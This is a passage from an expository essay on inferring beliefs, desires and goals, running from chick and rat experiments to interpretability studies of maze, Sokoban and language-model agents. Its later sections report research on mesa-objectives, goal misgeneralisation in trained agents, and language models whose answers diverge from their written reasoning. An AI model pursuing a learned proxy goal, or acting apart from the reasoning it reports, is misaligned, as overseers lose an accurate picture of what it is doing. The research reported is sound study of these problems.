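The obsessive-compulsive disorder study illustrates why the action has to *depend* on the belief. As its title indicates, what people do can fail to match what they know about the effects of their actions. A person may know that pressing no longer helps and press anyway, so asking her what she believes would not be enough to show that her pressing is goal-directed.

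### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

A harsher test makes the usual action prevent the outcome. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put hungry young chicks in a straight alley with a food cup they had already learned to eat from. The cup moved in the same direction as the chick. For half of the 40 chicks, it moved twice as far as they did, so walking 10 cm towards the cup left a chick 10 cm further from it, and walking 10 cm away brought it 10 cm closer. For the others, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

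Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the cup. For some chicks only the cup moved, and for others everything they could see moved with it.

| What moved | Trials in which the chick reached the cup, when it moved twice as far | When it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |
| Everything the chick could see | 22% | 94% |

The chicks in the reversed alley mostly chased the cup away. When the cup stayed still on the last day, they reached it in at least 97% of trials, so they could walk to food and wanted it. They seem to have lacked a belief about which way to walk that changed with experience.

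Some chicks did better than the averages suggest. Almost all the chicks for which only the cup moved learned at some point to walk to a piece of glitter tape that marked where they would meet the cup. They then got worse because they began turning towards the cup too early. Another chick learned to sidestep along the alley, facing the wall with its head up, until it was opposite the tape. It got the food in 54 of its last 60 trials, but whenever it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away as the others did.

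Hershberger takes the experiment to show that animals act to bring about an intended perception, here the sight of the cup getting larger, and that their muscles follow automatically. On this interpretation the chicks have a goal, but the mechanism for reaching it works only in normal surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson use the same experiment as evidence against explaining approach by beliefs and desires. The two readings are compatible if we treat belief and desire as separate criteria, because a chick can want the food without having any belief about how walking affects its chances of getting it.

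### Can an animal fail the test and still have beliefs?

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to this use of the chicks. The chicks in the reversed alley reached the cup in about 30% of trials, which might have been often enough to maintain a belief that approaching it leads to food. Similarly, a person may believe that her old car will start if she keeps turning the key, even if this works no more often.

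Heyes and Dickinson answer with an experiment on a pigeon that had come to peck at a light that regularly signalled food. The experimenters began cancelling the food whenever the pigeon pecked. It kept pecking, so the light no longer signalled food, and the pecking died out. Once the pigeon had stopped, food followed the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It completed this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking produced food, the food it received while *not* pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, that food led it to start pecking again.

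This answer works well for pigeons that peck at lights, but less clearly for the chicks, because Hershberger did not describe their mistakes as following such a cycle. A chick that improves for several days and then begins to turn too soon could be impatient.

Allen and Bekoff also argued more generally that no experiment can test a single belief by itself. If a rat goes on pressing after we have changed the food, it may have no desire for the food, or we may not have changed the desire we meant to change. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give the thirsty rats as an example. Anyone who tested them before they had drunk sugar water while thirsty would have wrongly concluded that their pressing wasn't based on a desire. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* adds that an animal can fail because it doesn't know what its action causes, doesn't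 register what the outcome is worth, or can't put the two together. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence that an animal has beliefs and desires than failing is that it lacks them.

Allen and Bekoff would also count behaviour that is not a rational means to anything as evidence of a belief. A predator may have a "search image" of its prey, and a bee may have a map of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson ask how we could distinguish such behaviour from behaviour caused by states that represent nothing. They argue that we have to test animals in unusual surroundings, because evolution has fitted them to their usual ones, where even a reflex will look sensible. That seems right as a rule for experimenters, but an animal could still have beliefs about things nobody has found a way to test.

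### The search for habits in people

In a 2009 study, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that long practice turns goal-directed pressing into a habit in people, as it does in rats. Volunteers pressed keys for two snacks, for one day or for three, and then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

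*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, and the students almost stopped responding to the signal for that wrist after either amount of training. In another experiment, 43 people practised some responses five times as much as other responses. They were no worse at withholding the more practised responses when the coins those responses earned lost their value.

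Two of the five closely repeated Tricomi's experiment. At New York University, 64 people pressed keys for M&Ms and corn chips and then ate one of the two until they wanted no more.

| Length of training | Average presses in training | Change in presses per second for the snack they still wanted | Change for the snack they were full of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 |
| 3 days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 |

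If the extra training had produced a habit, the two changes should have been closer together after three days than after one. They were slightly further apart, but not by enough to mean much. De Wit and colleagues had also kept a feature that favours habits in rats. A reward becomes available about every ten seconds, so pressing five times a second earns little more than pressing once a second.

Two later replications, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found no effect of extra training, but the researchers interpreted this differently. Most people in both training groups pressed about as much after eating their fill as before, so perhaps the task creates habits within a day and further training adds nothing.

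Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it at once and could have been saving it for later. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* raises a similar doubt about smokers who kept working for cigarettes after smoking one, since regular smokers know they will soon want another.

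Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money. Their 107 participants pressed keys to collect diamonds and gold bars, and then read that gold would now reduce their payment. The amount of training again made no significant difference to how much people cut back on gold compared with diamonds. The researchers also sorted participants by how much their behaviour had changed. The more responsive group included 56% of those with one day of training and 77% of those with three days. If habits had already formed on the first day, more training should not have made people more responsive.

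People who changed their behaviour less also tended to find the gold less unpleasant after the announcement. The correlation was 0.32, and in the data from Pool's and Gera's experiments it was 0.20 and 0.28. These modest correlations support the view that some apparent habits were attempts to get something the person still wanted, but they leave most of the variation between people unexplained.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that a contingency test in which responding prevents the reward also did not reveal habits in people.

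Researchers have had more success detecting habits in people when they gave them less time to respond. Participants who had to respond very quickly made the habitual response even when it was no longer the right one, but the same participants chose correctly when they had longer to prepare. A slower test can therefore miss a person's habit, because she has time to work out what she wants and override it.

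## Models and programs that state beliefs and desires explicitly

An experimenter who makes a rat's food aversive is trying to change a desire without changing a belief, but can't observe either one. In a computer model, a researcher can store beliefs and desires as separate variables and change one directly. She can then calculate what an agent that wants the same food would do if it believed the food was somewhere else. She couldn't calculate this from a single record of the agent's usual behavior. The calculation requires a list of everything the agent might want or believe, so these models mostly describe small artificial worlds.

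### Inferring a goal from a path

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. At various points they stopped the animation and asked how likely each goal was. They compared the answers with a method called inverse planning. Planning works out which actions would best achieve a goal, and inverse planning uses Bayes' rule to work back from the actions to the goal:

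*P*(goal | actions) ∝ *P*(actions | goal) × *P*(goal),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". To calculate *P*(actions | goal), they assumed that every step has a small cost, so the dot usually takes a short route but sometimes makes a mistake.

In some mazes, a wall stood between the dot and the goals, with a gap on the shortest route to goal B. When the dot went around the wall, people thought B was less likely to be its goal than when the wall had no gap. A dot heading for B would have used the gap. Inverse planning gives the same result because it compares the dot's path with the other routes it could have taken.

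The version that best matched people's answers, with a correlation of 0.97, allowed the dot to change its goal along the way. A much simpler rule, that the dot is heading for whichever goal it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. The two differed mainly at a few points where the latest step was ambiguous and people relied on the earlier part of the path.

None of these versions had a variable for belief, because Baker and colleagues assumed that the dot knew the whole maze.

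### The student and the food trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. A building hides a second parking space, which might hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

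We can reproduce this inference by hand with a simplified model. There are six ways to rank the three trucks, and we suppose the student was sure that the hidden space held the Lebanese truck, sure that it held the Mexican truck, or sure that it was empty. That makes 18 combinations of desire and belief, which we treat as equally likely. At each of his two decisions, he has a 0.9 probability of doing what best serves his desires, given his beliefs.

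Walking around the building makes sense only if he expects a truck he prefers to the Korean one, and coming back makes sense only if he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. Only one combination of beliefs and preferences explains both decisions. Under that combination, their joint probability is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Under the others, it is 0.09 or 0.01.

| What we have seen | Probability that he ranks Mexican first, Korean second and Lebanese last, and expected the Mexican truck | Probability that he expected the Mexican truck, whatever his ranking |
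|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6% | 33% |
| He walks around the building | 14% | 45% |
| He sees the Lebanese truck and comes back | 40% | 58% |

If we rule out false beliefs, the student must have known that the Lebanese truck was there, and every ranking makes one of his decisions a mistake. He should not have set out if he prefers Korean food, and he should not have come back if he prefers Lebanese. All six rankings stay equally likely, so we learn nothing about what he wants. If we allow false beliefs but assume walking takes no effort, he could have made the detour for no reason, and we learn nothing about what he expected to find.

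In the full model, a belief is a probability for each thing the hidden space might contain, and a desire is a utility for each truck. The model calculates what the student can see from each position and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. The probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power *β* × the action's expected utility, so a higher *β* means the student makes fewer mistakes.

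### How closely the models match people's judgements

In one experiment, 16 people rated the walker's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios of this kind. In another, 176 people saw only the walker's path and had to infer where three food carts were. They knew which carts he preferred and that either of his two favourites might be closed. Baker and colleagues compared both sets of answers with the full model, with versions that left out false beliefs or the effort of walking, and with a rule that used only the direction of movement.

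| Model | Correlation with people's ratings of desires | With their ratings of beliefs | With their ratings of where the carts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| No false beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No walking costs | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs made the model worse at matching judgements of both desire and belief, as we would expect from the hand calculation. The belief ratings alone are weaker evidence for the full model, because the movement rule matched them about as well. But that rule needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and another 48 for the second, while the full model used the same principles in both.

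These correlations measure how well the model predicts observers' judgements. The experimenters drew the paths, so the study had no real student whose choice of lunch the model could predict. They also left out five scenarios whose paths didn't fit the assumption of rationality. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others are rational even when they are not. If so, a model could match our judgements perfectly and still be wrong about the person we are judging.

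We could use the same calculation to predict a real student. If the Mexican and Korean trucks are both in plain view and equally near the next day, the simplified model gives a 64% probability that he goes to the Mexican one. If a friend tells him that the Mexican truck has broken down, we change only his belief in the model and expect him to go straight to the Korean truck. Someone who had only recorded his route would have no reason to expect that. The prediction could still fail if he has noticed a long queue, because we have assumed that he chooses only by cuisine.

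Larger settings also make the calculation much harder. Finding the best plan for someone with incomplete information is intractable in general, and the researchers used approximations even for the food trucks. The method also assumes that the walker is an agent, which Orseau and colleagues designed their comparison of agents and devices to test.

### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

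A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program stores its beliefs and desires separately, so an engineer can read them directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. The design draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a combination of belief and desire. For example, someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train stops comparing it with other trains, works out how to get to the station, and turns down a meeting that would make her late.

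Rao and Georgeff (1991) turned much of Bratman's theory into a formal logic that gives intention the same status as belief and desire. Theorists and programmers had worked largely separately, and Rao and Georgeff (1995) tried to connect their work in *BDI Agents*. A gap remained because, as Rao (1996) explains, proving anything in the full logics was so complex that working programs tended to store beliefs, desires and intentions as simple data structures instead.

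Suppose that a BDI program controls a robot in an office building, and its desires include having a parcel on the third floor. One decision cycle might go like this:

1. The program reads its sensors and adds "the lift is working" to its beliefs.
2. It searches a library of plans for any that would satisfy the desire and whose conditions match its beliefs. It finds one plan that uses the lift and another that uses a ramp.
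3. It rejects any plan that conflicts with its existing intentions, chooses the lift from those that are left, and stores that plan as an intention.
4. It carries out the next step of the plan, which is to call the lift.
5. It deletes any intentions that it believes it has completed or can't complete, and starts again.

This lets us make fairly precise predictions. If we change the stored belief about the lift before the second step, the robot should take the ramp. If the lift fails later, the robot's behaviour depends on when its program drops an intention. Under blind commitment, a term from Rao and Georgeff's theory, a program keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded, so the robot would wait by the lift indefinitely. Our robot would give up, because its program deletes intentions that it believes are impossible.

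### What a proof about beliefs leaves open

In *Formal Methods in DAI*, Singh, Rao and Georgeff warn that people are using agent programs in places where a failure could easily cost life or property. Testing can cover only some of the situations that such a program might meet. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues therefore apply model checking to BDI programs, including ones for unmanned aircraft. Model checking examines every possible run of a program, or of a simplified version of it. For an aircraft, the rule to check might be

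always not (the program chooses to land at a site *and* believes that landing there is unsafe).

The researchers replace the aircraft's sensors with a source that can supply every combination of readings. Ten yes-or-no readings give 1,024 combinations in one cycle and more than a million sequences over two, so the checker saves time by skipping program states it has already examined. If some run breaks the rule, the checker gives the programmer that run as a counterexample. If none does, the rule holds even for combinations of readings that nobody would have thought to test, a guarantee that no number of successful test flights could provide.

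The rule refers to what the program *believes* is unsafe because nobody can describe the real world completely enough to prove what will happen in it. If the camera's software mistakes a pond for a field, the aircraft can land in the pond without breaking the rule. The proof doesn't cover this software, which is often a neural network.

A program that never forms the belief that a site is unsafe satisfies the rule wherever it lands. The programmer can add a second rule, that the program must form this belief whenever the sensors report an obstacle, but then she depends on the sensors to be accurate. She also has to anticipate the dangers. A program with no way to represent thin ice can't believe that a frozen lake is unsafe because its ice is thin.

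### Language agents with written beliefs

A language agent can write down beliefs that no programmer anticipated. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes such an agent as a language model connected to files that record its observations, beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary sentences. Its main example is the characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023 for the simulated town of Smallville. The program retrieves the memories most relevant to a character's situation, and the language model uses them to write a plan for the day and revise it as things happen.

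Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these characters have beliefs and desires according to most leading theories. The exceptions include theories on which desire involves a disposition to feel pleasure, and theories that define beliefs by how human minds in particular work. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and an instrumentalist would find it hard to explain all her conversations without mentioning that goal. A realist could point to the stored sentence that states the goal, which has content and appears to influence what she does.

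This argument depends on whether the stored sentences govern what the character does. A diary that says "I want to get fit" is poor evidence of a desire if its owner never acts on it. Park and colleagues reported that twelve other characters heard about the party, but only five came. Three of the absent characters said they had other commitments, while four said they were interested but had not planned to go. This shows that we can't infer the characters' behaviour directly from their files. It doesn't show that they lack desires, because people also fail to plan for things they say interest them.

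Behaviour can also have causes that aren't written in any file. Park and colleagues found their characters too agreeable, apparently because of how developers had trained the language model. The host of the party rarely turned down a suggestion, even one that didn't match her interests. If she had a desire to please, it was in the language model rather than in her written description.

Later experiments measured how closely language models follow their own written reasoning. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning or cut it short. The final answer often changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others. In 2025 Thomas Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2, a fairly small model, play a simple gambling game and reason in writing before choosing an option. The reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When it was correct, the model still chose the option that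 had given the highest rewards so far in 58% of cases, and the option its reasoning favoured in only 21%. Further training on the game reduced this gap.

Heyes and Dickinson required that an animal's action depend on its belief. We can apply the same test here by editing a sentence that states a belief and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This is much easier than giving a rat a new belief. But the results for one task may not hold for another, so we would have to repeat the test for each kind of behaviour we wanted to predict.

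### One policy, many pairs of planner and reward

When nobody has written down a person's beliefs and desires, we have to infer them from behaviour, which requires an assumption about how the person turns them into actions. The food-truck model assumes that the student usually picks the better option. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows what happens without that assumption.

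They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of her biases and mistakes. Even if we know her whole policy *π*, many pairs fit it exactly:

- a rational planner with the reward *R*, if she is in fact rational
- an anti-rational planner, which always does the worst thing it can, with the reward −*R*
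- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces *π*, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a point for each action that *π* prescribes, as for the twitching robot.

Any reward function fits any policy if we choose the planner to suit it. For example, a student who eats at the Korean truck every day might love Korean food, or he might hate it and be very bad at getting what he wants.

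If we chose the simplest explanation, we would tend to choose a wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning any pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. The pairs that we can construct directly from *π* are about as short as any that fit it. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail, including, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

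The claim about realistic accounts is a conjecture, as they acknowledge, since nobody has precisely defined a reasonable account of human irrationality. The result about opposites is more secure, though it assumes that a minus sign adds little to a program's length in the chosen programming language.

A rational planner with reward *R* and an anti-rational planner with reward −*R* behave identically in every environment, so choosing between them makes no difference to prediction. A satnav that minimises travel time could also be described as wanting long journeys and failing to find them, though nobody would describe it that way. If a desire is by definition a state that moves a system to bring something about, we can dismiss the anti-rational reading of a competent system. The choice matters a great deal to anyone trying to help a person, because if she wants *R*, helping her to get −*R*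 would be about as harmful as possible.

The definition doesn't settle what people want when they sometimes fail to act on their desires. A man who keeps smoking after saying he wants to stop may have changed his mind or be acting against his own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational to choose between such readings. Behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions. People often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, so they presumably share some of them.

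### How far rewards can be identified

If we do assume a particular planner, we can recover much more. Some ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by two, for example, leaves the person's preferences the same. Another ambiguity comes from rewards that cancel out along the way. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let *γ* be the discount factor, which says how much a reward is worth one step later. We can then replace *R* with

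*R* + *γ*Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

without changing which policy is best. This is like paying someone to enter each room and taking the money back when she leaves. Every route from the same starting point gains the same amount overall, so her choices can't tell us whether the payments exist.

Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that we can often remove this ambiguity by observing the person under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Changes to her rewards that cancel out in one case generally don't in the other, so we can recover her reward function except for an added constant. They assume that her choices follow the same kind of rule as in the food-truck model, so their result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's.

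Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have since shown that even fairly small errors in the assumed planner, such as a slightly wrong discount factor, can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. More observations may only make us more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose our student prefers Mexican food but never remembers to check the space behind the building, where the Mexican truck always parks. If we assume that he knows it is there and makes only random mistakes, at a rate of one in ten, each Korean lunch multiplies the odds that he prefers Korean food by nine, and five lunches multiply them by 59,049.

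We can learn someone's planner by watching her in tasks where we already know what she wants. A chess player who has bet on herself presumably wants to win, so we can treat her bad moves as mistakes and look for patterns in them. But to use those patterns to infer what she wants from what she eats for lunch, we would have to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes when she chooses food.

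## Finding beliefs, goals and plans inside trained networks

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument concerns an observer who sees only a person's behavior. Researchers who study a neural network can also see its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. These numbers have no labels, so we first have to decide what would count as finding a belief or a goal among them.

### An objective inside the network

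*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it isn't an optimiser, though the person who designed it by comparing possible ways to hold the water was one.

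The algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimiser, since it searches for settings of the network that score well on the training objective. The trained network may also run a search of its own, and Hubinger and colleagues call the objective of that search the mesa-objective. Training produces the mesa-objective without any programmer choosing it, and it may agree with the training objective only in the situations that training covered.

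Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets a point for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to look for doors or to look for red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, either kind of agent might find its way competently, but one would go to a door and the other to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimiser to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in new conditions, because it calculates its actions from that objective. To forecast what it will do, we need to know what the objective is. They also acknowledge that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

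Some AI safety researchers object that this definition groups a process that makes one small improvement after another with a person who plans years ahead. They also ask what "explicitly represented" means, since it isn't obvious that a human brain represents anything explicitly. If a system has to store its objective in one place, as a digital thermostat stores its target temperature, people may not have objectives. If any internal state that affects behaviour counts, then so does the position of the metal balls on Watt's governor.

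### What would count as a belief

We can make "explicitly represented" testable by requiring that we can decode the information from the network, that the network uses it to select actions, and that changing it changes the network's behaviour as we would expect from the information's content.

Suppose a trained network controls a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, and we can use a probe to detect from the network's activations whether the lift is working. The network may contain this information without using it, just as a network that counts cars in photographs may register the shadows well enough for us to work out the time of day, though the time doesn't affect its count. To test whether the robot's network uses the information, we could give it the activations that usually go with a broken lift while the lift is working. If the robot takes the ramp, we have good evidence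 that those activations work like a belief about the lift. If it drives into a wall, we may only have damaged the network.

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four standards for calling a state in a language model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the state should usually match the truth, it shouldn't represent the lift as both working and broken, it should work the same way for other subjects as for lifts, and the model should use it. Our robot could meet the three conditions above with a single isolated state that concerned only the lift. From that state we could predict when the robot takes the ramp, but not what it does at a locked door.

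In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers try to read a network's propositional attitudes, such as believing that a parcel is on the third floor or wanting it to be there. Researchers would have to identify the attitude as well as the content "parcel on the third floor", because the belief and the desire share that content but lead to different behaviour. A robot that wants the parcel on the third floor should carry it up, while one that believes it is already there should leave it alone.

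### Two goals that fit the same training

The agent with the red doors was imaginary, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained real agents whose rewards fitted two goals equally well. In new surroundings, such an agent can show what they call goal misgeneralisation, where it still acts capably but earns little reward because it seems to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. To distinguish this from incompetence, they require the system to be classed as an agent in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices.

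One agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. A second agent learned to fetch cheese from the top right corner of a maze, and went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. A third learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

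The fourth agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Collecting keys had helped it earn rewards in training, and in the test mazes it behaved as if collecting keys were a goal in itself.

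A single surprising test isn't enough to identify the goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin or simply moving right, and further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured the second explanation. They also found that the part of the network that chooses moves and the part that estimates future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. A researcher who found only the substitute used to estimate reward, and took it for the agent's goal, could have predicted the agent's moves wrongly.

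More varied training makes agents more likely to pursue the intended goal. The CoinRun agents went for the coin much more reliably when the experimenters had placed it at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere. The maze agent, however, kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

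*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar maze, where the cheese is usually in one corner and occasionally at a random spot. Regret is the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score, and a minimax approach tries to make the largest gap as small as possible. If the cheese were elsewhere in 1% of the mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner would lose little on average but could fail completely in those mazes. A method that concentrates on the worst cases is therefore more likely to correct it.

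### Cheese in the maze network

Varying the training makes a bad goal less likely, but it doesn't show what a particular network has learned. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a network of 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares.

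They first studied the agent's behaviour, without looking inside the network, in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the walk.

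The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each of which is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, the high values marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. These channels therefore affect the agent's choice mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

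They could also redirect the agent by raising just one of 32,768 numbers, at a chosen point on one channel's map. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched that point. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

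The researchers could use the channels to predict that the agent would walk past some cheese to an empty square, and roughly which square it would choose. The agent's behaviour alone would have given us no reason to expect this.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but "a belief about where the cheese is" seems to fit better. The agent sometimes ignored the place that the researchers had marked, just as it sometimes ignored the real cheese. The channels show where the network registers cheese, and something else determines whether the agent goes there.

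Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese present, then subtracted it from the activations while the agent was choosing its moves. The agent became much less likely to head for the cheese, often acting as if it couldn't see any. Adding the difference had no effect. If the difference measured how much the agent wanted cheese, we would expect adding it to make the agent more likely to head for the cheese.

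The maze study showed that researchers could edit a trained network's representation of its surroundings and predict the result. It provided little evidence about whether a network plans its actions in advance, which later studies examined.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that had learned to solve puzzles with four boxes on an 8 × 8 grid. The network is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no separate world model. Other researchers had already found that networks of this type solve more puzzles if they have extra time before they move. This suggests planning, though a complicated set of rules of thumb might produce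 the same improvement.

For every square, Bush and colleagues looked for the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Nobody can read these directions off the board, because they depend on what the network does for the rest of the game.

Each probe received only the 32 activations at one square's position in one layer, and had 160 adjustable weights. A large probe might have solved the puzzle itself, but one this small could do little more than read information already in the activations. Probes trained on the board instead of the activations did far worse, so the answers are not obvious from the contents of a square. These results don't show whether the network uses the information.

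When drawn on the board, the decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans came to match its later behaviour more closely. During training, readable plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from waiting.

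To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a long route and a short one that the network would normally take. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. They tried this on 200 puzzles where the player had two routes and 200 where a box did, then repeated it with random patterns of similar strength.

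| Layer edited | Player takes the long route: probe's pattern | Random pattern | Box takes the long route: probe's pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Most of the random patterns varied greatly in how often they worked, and on average they sent the player the long way in about 30% of cases. With only two routes, any disturbance that stops the network from choosing the short one may make it choose the long one. The best evidence is therefore the result for boxes in the third layer, where the probe's pattern succeeded about twenty times as often as a random one.

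An observer who can read the network's plan can predict which way a box will go before the player touches it, and can also predict that a particular edit to the network's activations will send the box the long way round. Someone who had only watched the network solve other puzzles would probably have predicted the short route. According to some theorems, a competent agent must have a world model, but we couldn't use them to work out which activations to edit.

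These plans meet all three conditions for explicit representation. Whether the network is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense is less clear, because that also requires an explicitly represented objective. Bush and colleagues looked for plans but did not look for a score the network uses to rank them, and their evidence that it evaluates plans is mainly examples of it revising one.

### A language model on a grid

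A Sokoban network learns one game from scratch, while a language model receives its task in words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, on grids written as text, with one symbol for each wall, open square, goal and so on. The model's instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it reasoned briefly in writing before choosing each move.

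The model could always see the whole grid. Arghal and colleagues had also tried hiding parts of it, but the model then walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. A stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, also backtracked needlessly. Showing the whole grid keeps researchers from mistaking poor memory for a failure to pursue the goal. It also means that if the model gets the goal's location wrong, it has misread the grid.

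They generated ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each grid. They counted a move as accurate if it lay on a shortest route to the goal. Accuracy fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 84.1% on 11 × 11 and 78.7% on 15 × 15. Accuracy was 100% on grids without internal walls and 66.6% on the most maze-like ones.

They then reflected the grids, rotated them, transposed them, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. A model that habitually headed for one corner, like Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, would have done much worse on many of the altered grids. The result therefore supports the claim that the model aims for the goal square rather than for a place where the goal usually is.

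The model also succeeded every time at a task with stages, in which it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

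Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. The wording of the task may be a simpler explanation. Even in grids with no door, the instructions stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open a door. Both explanations predict that a useless key will attract the model, but if the wording is responsible, deleting that instruction should remove most of the attraction.

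### The model's map and plans

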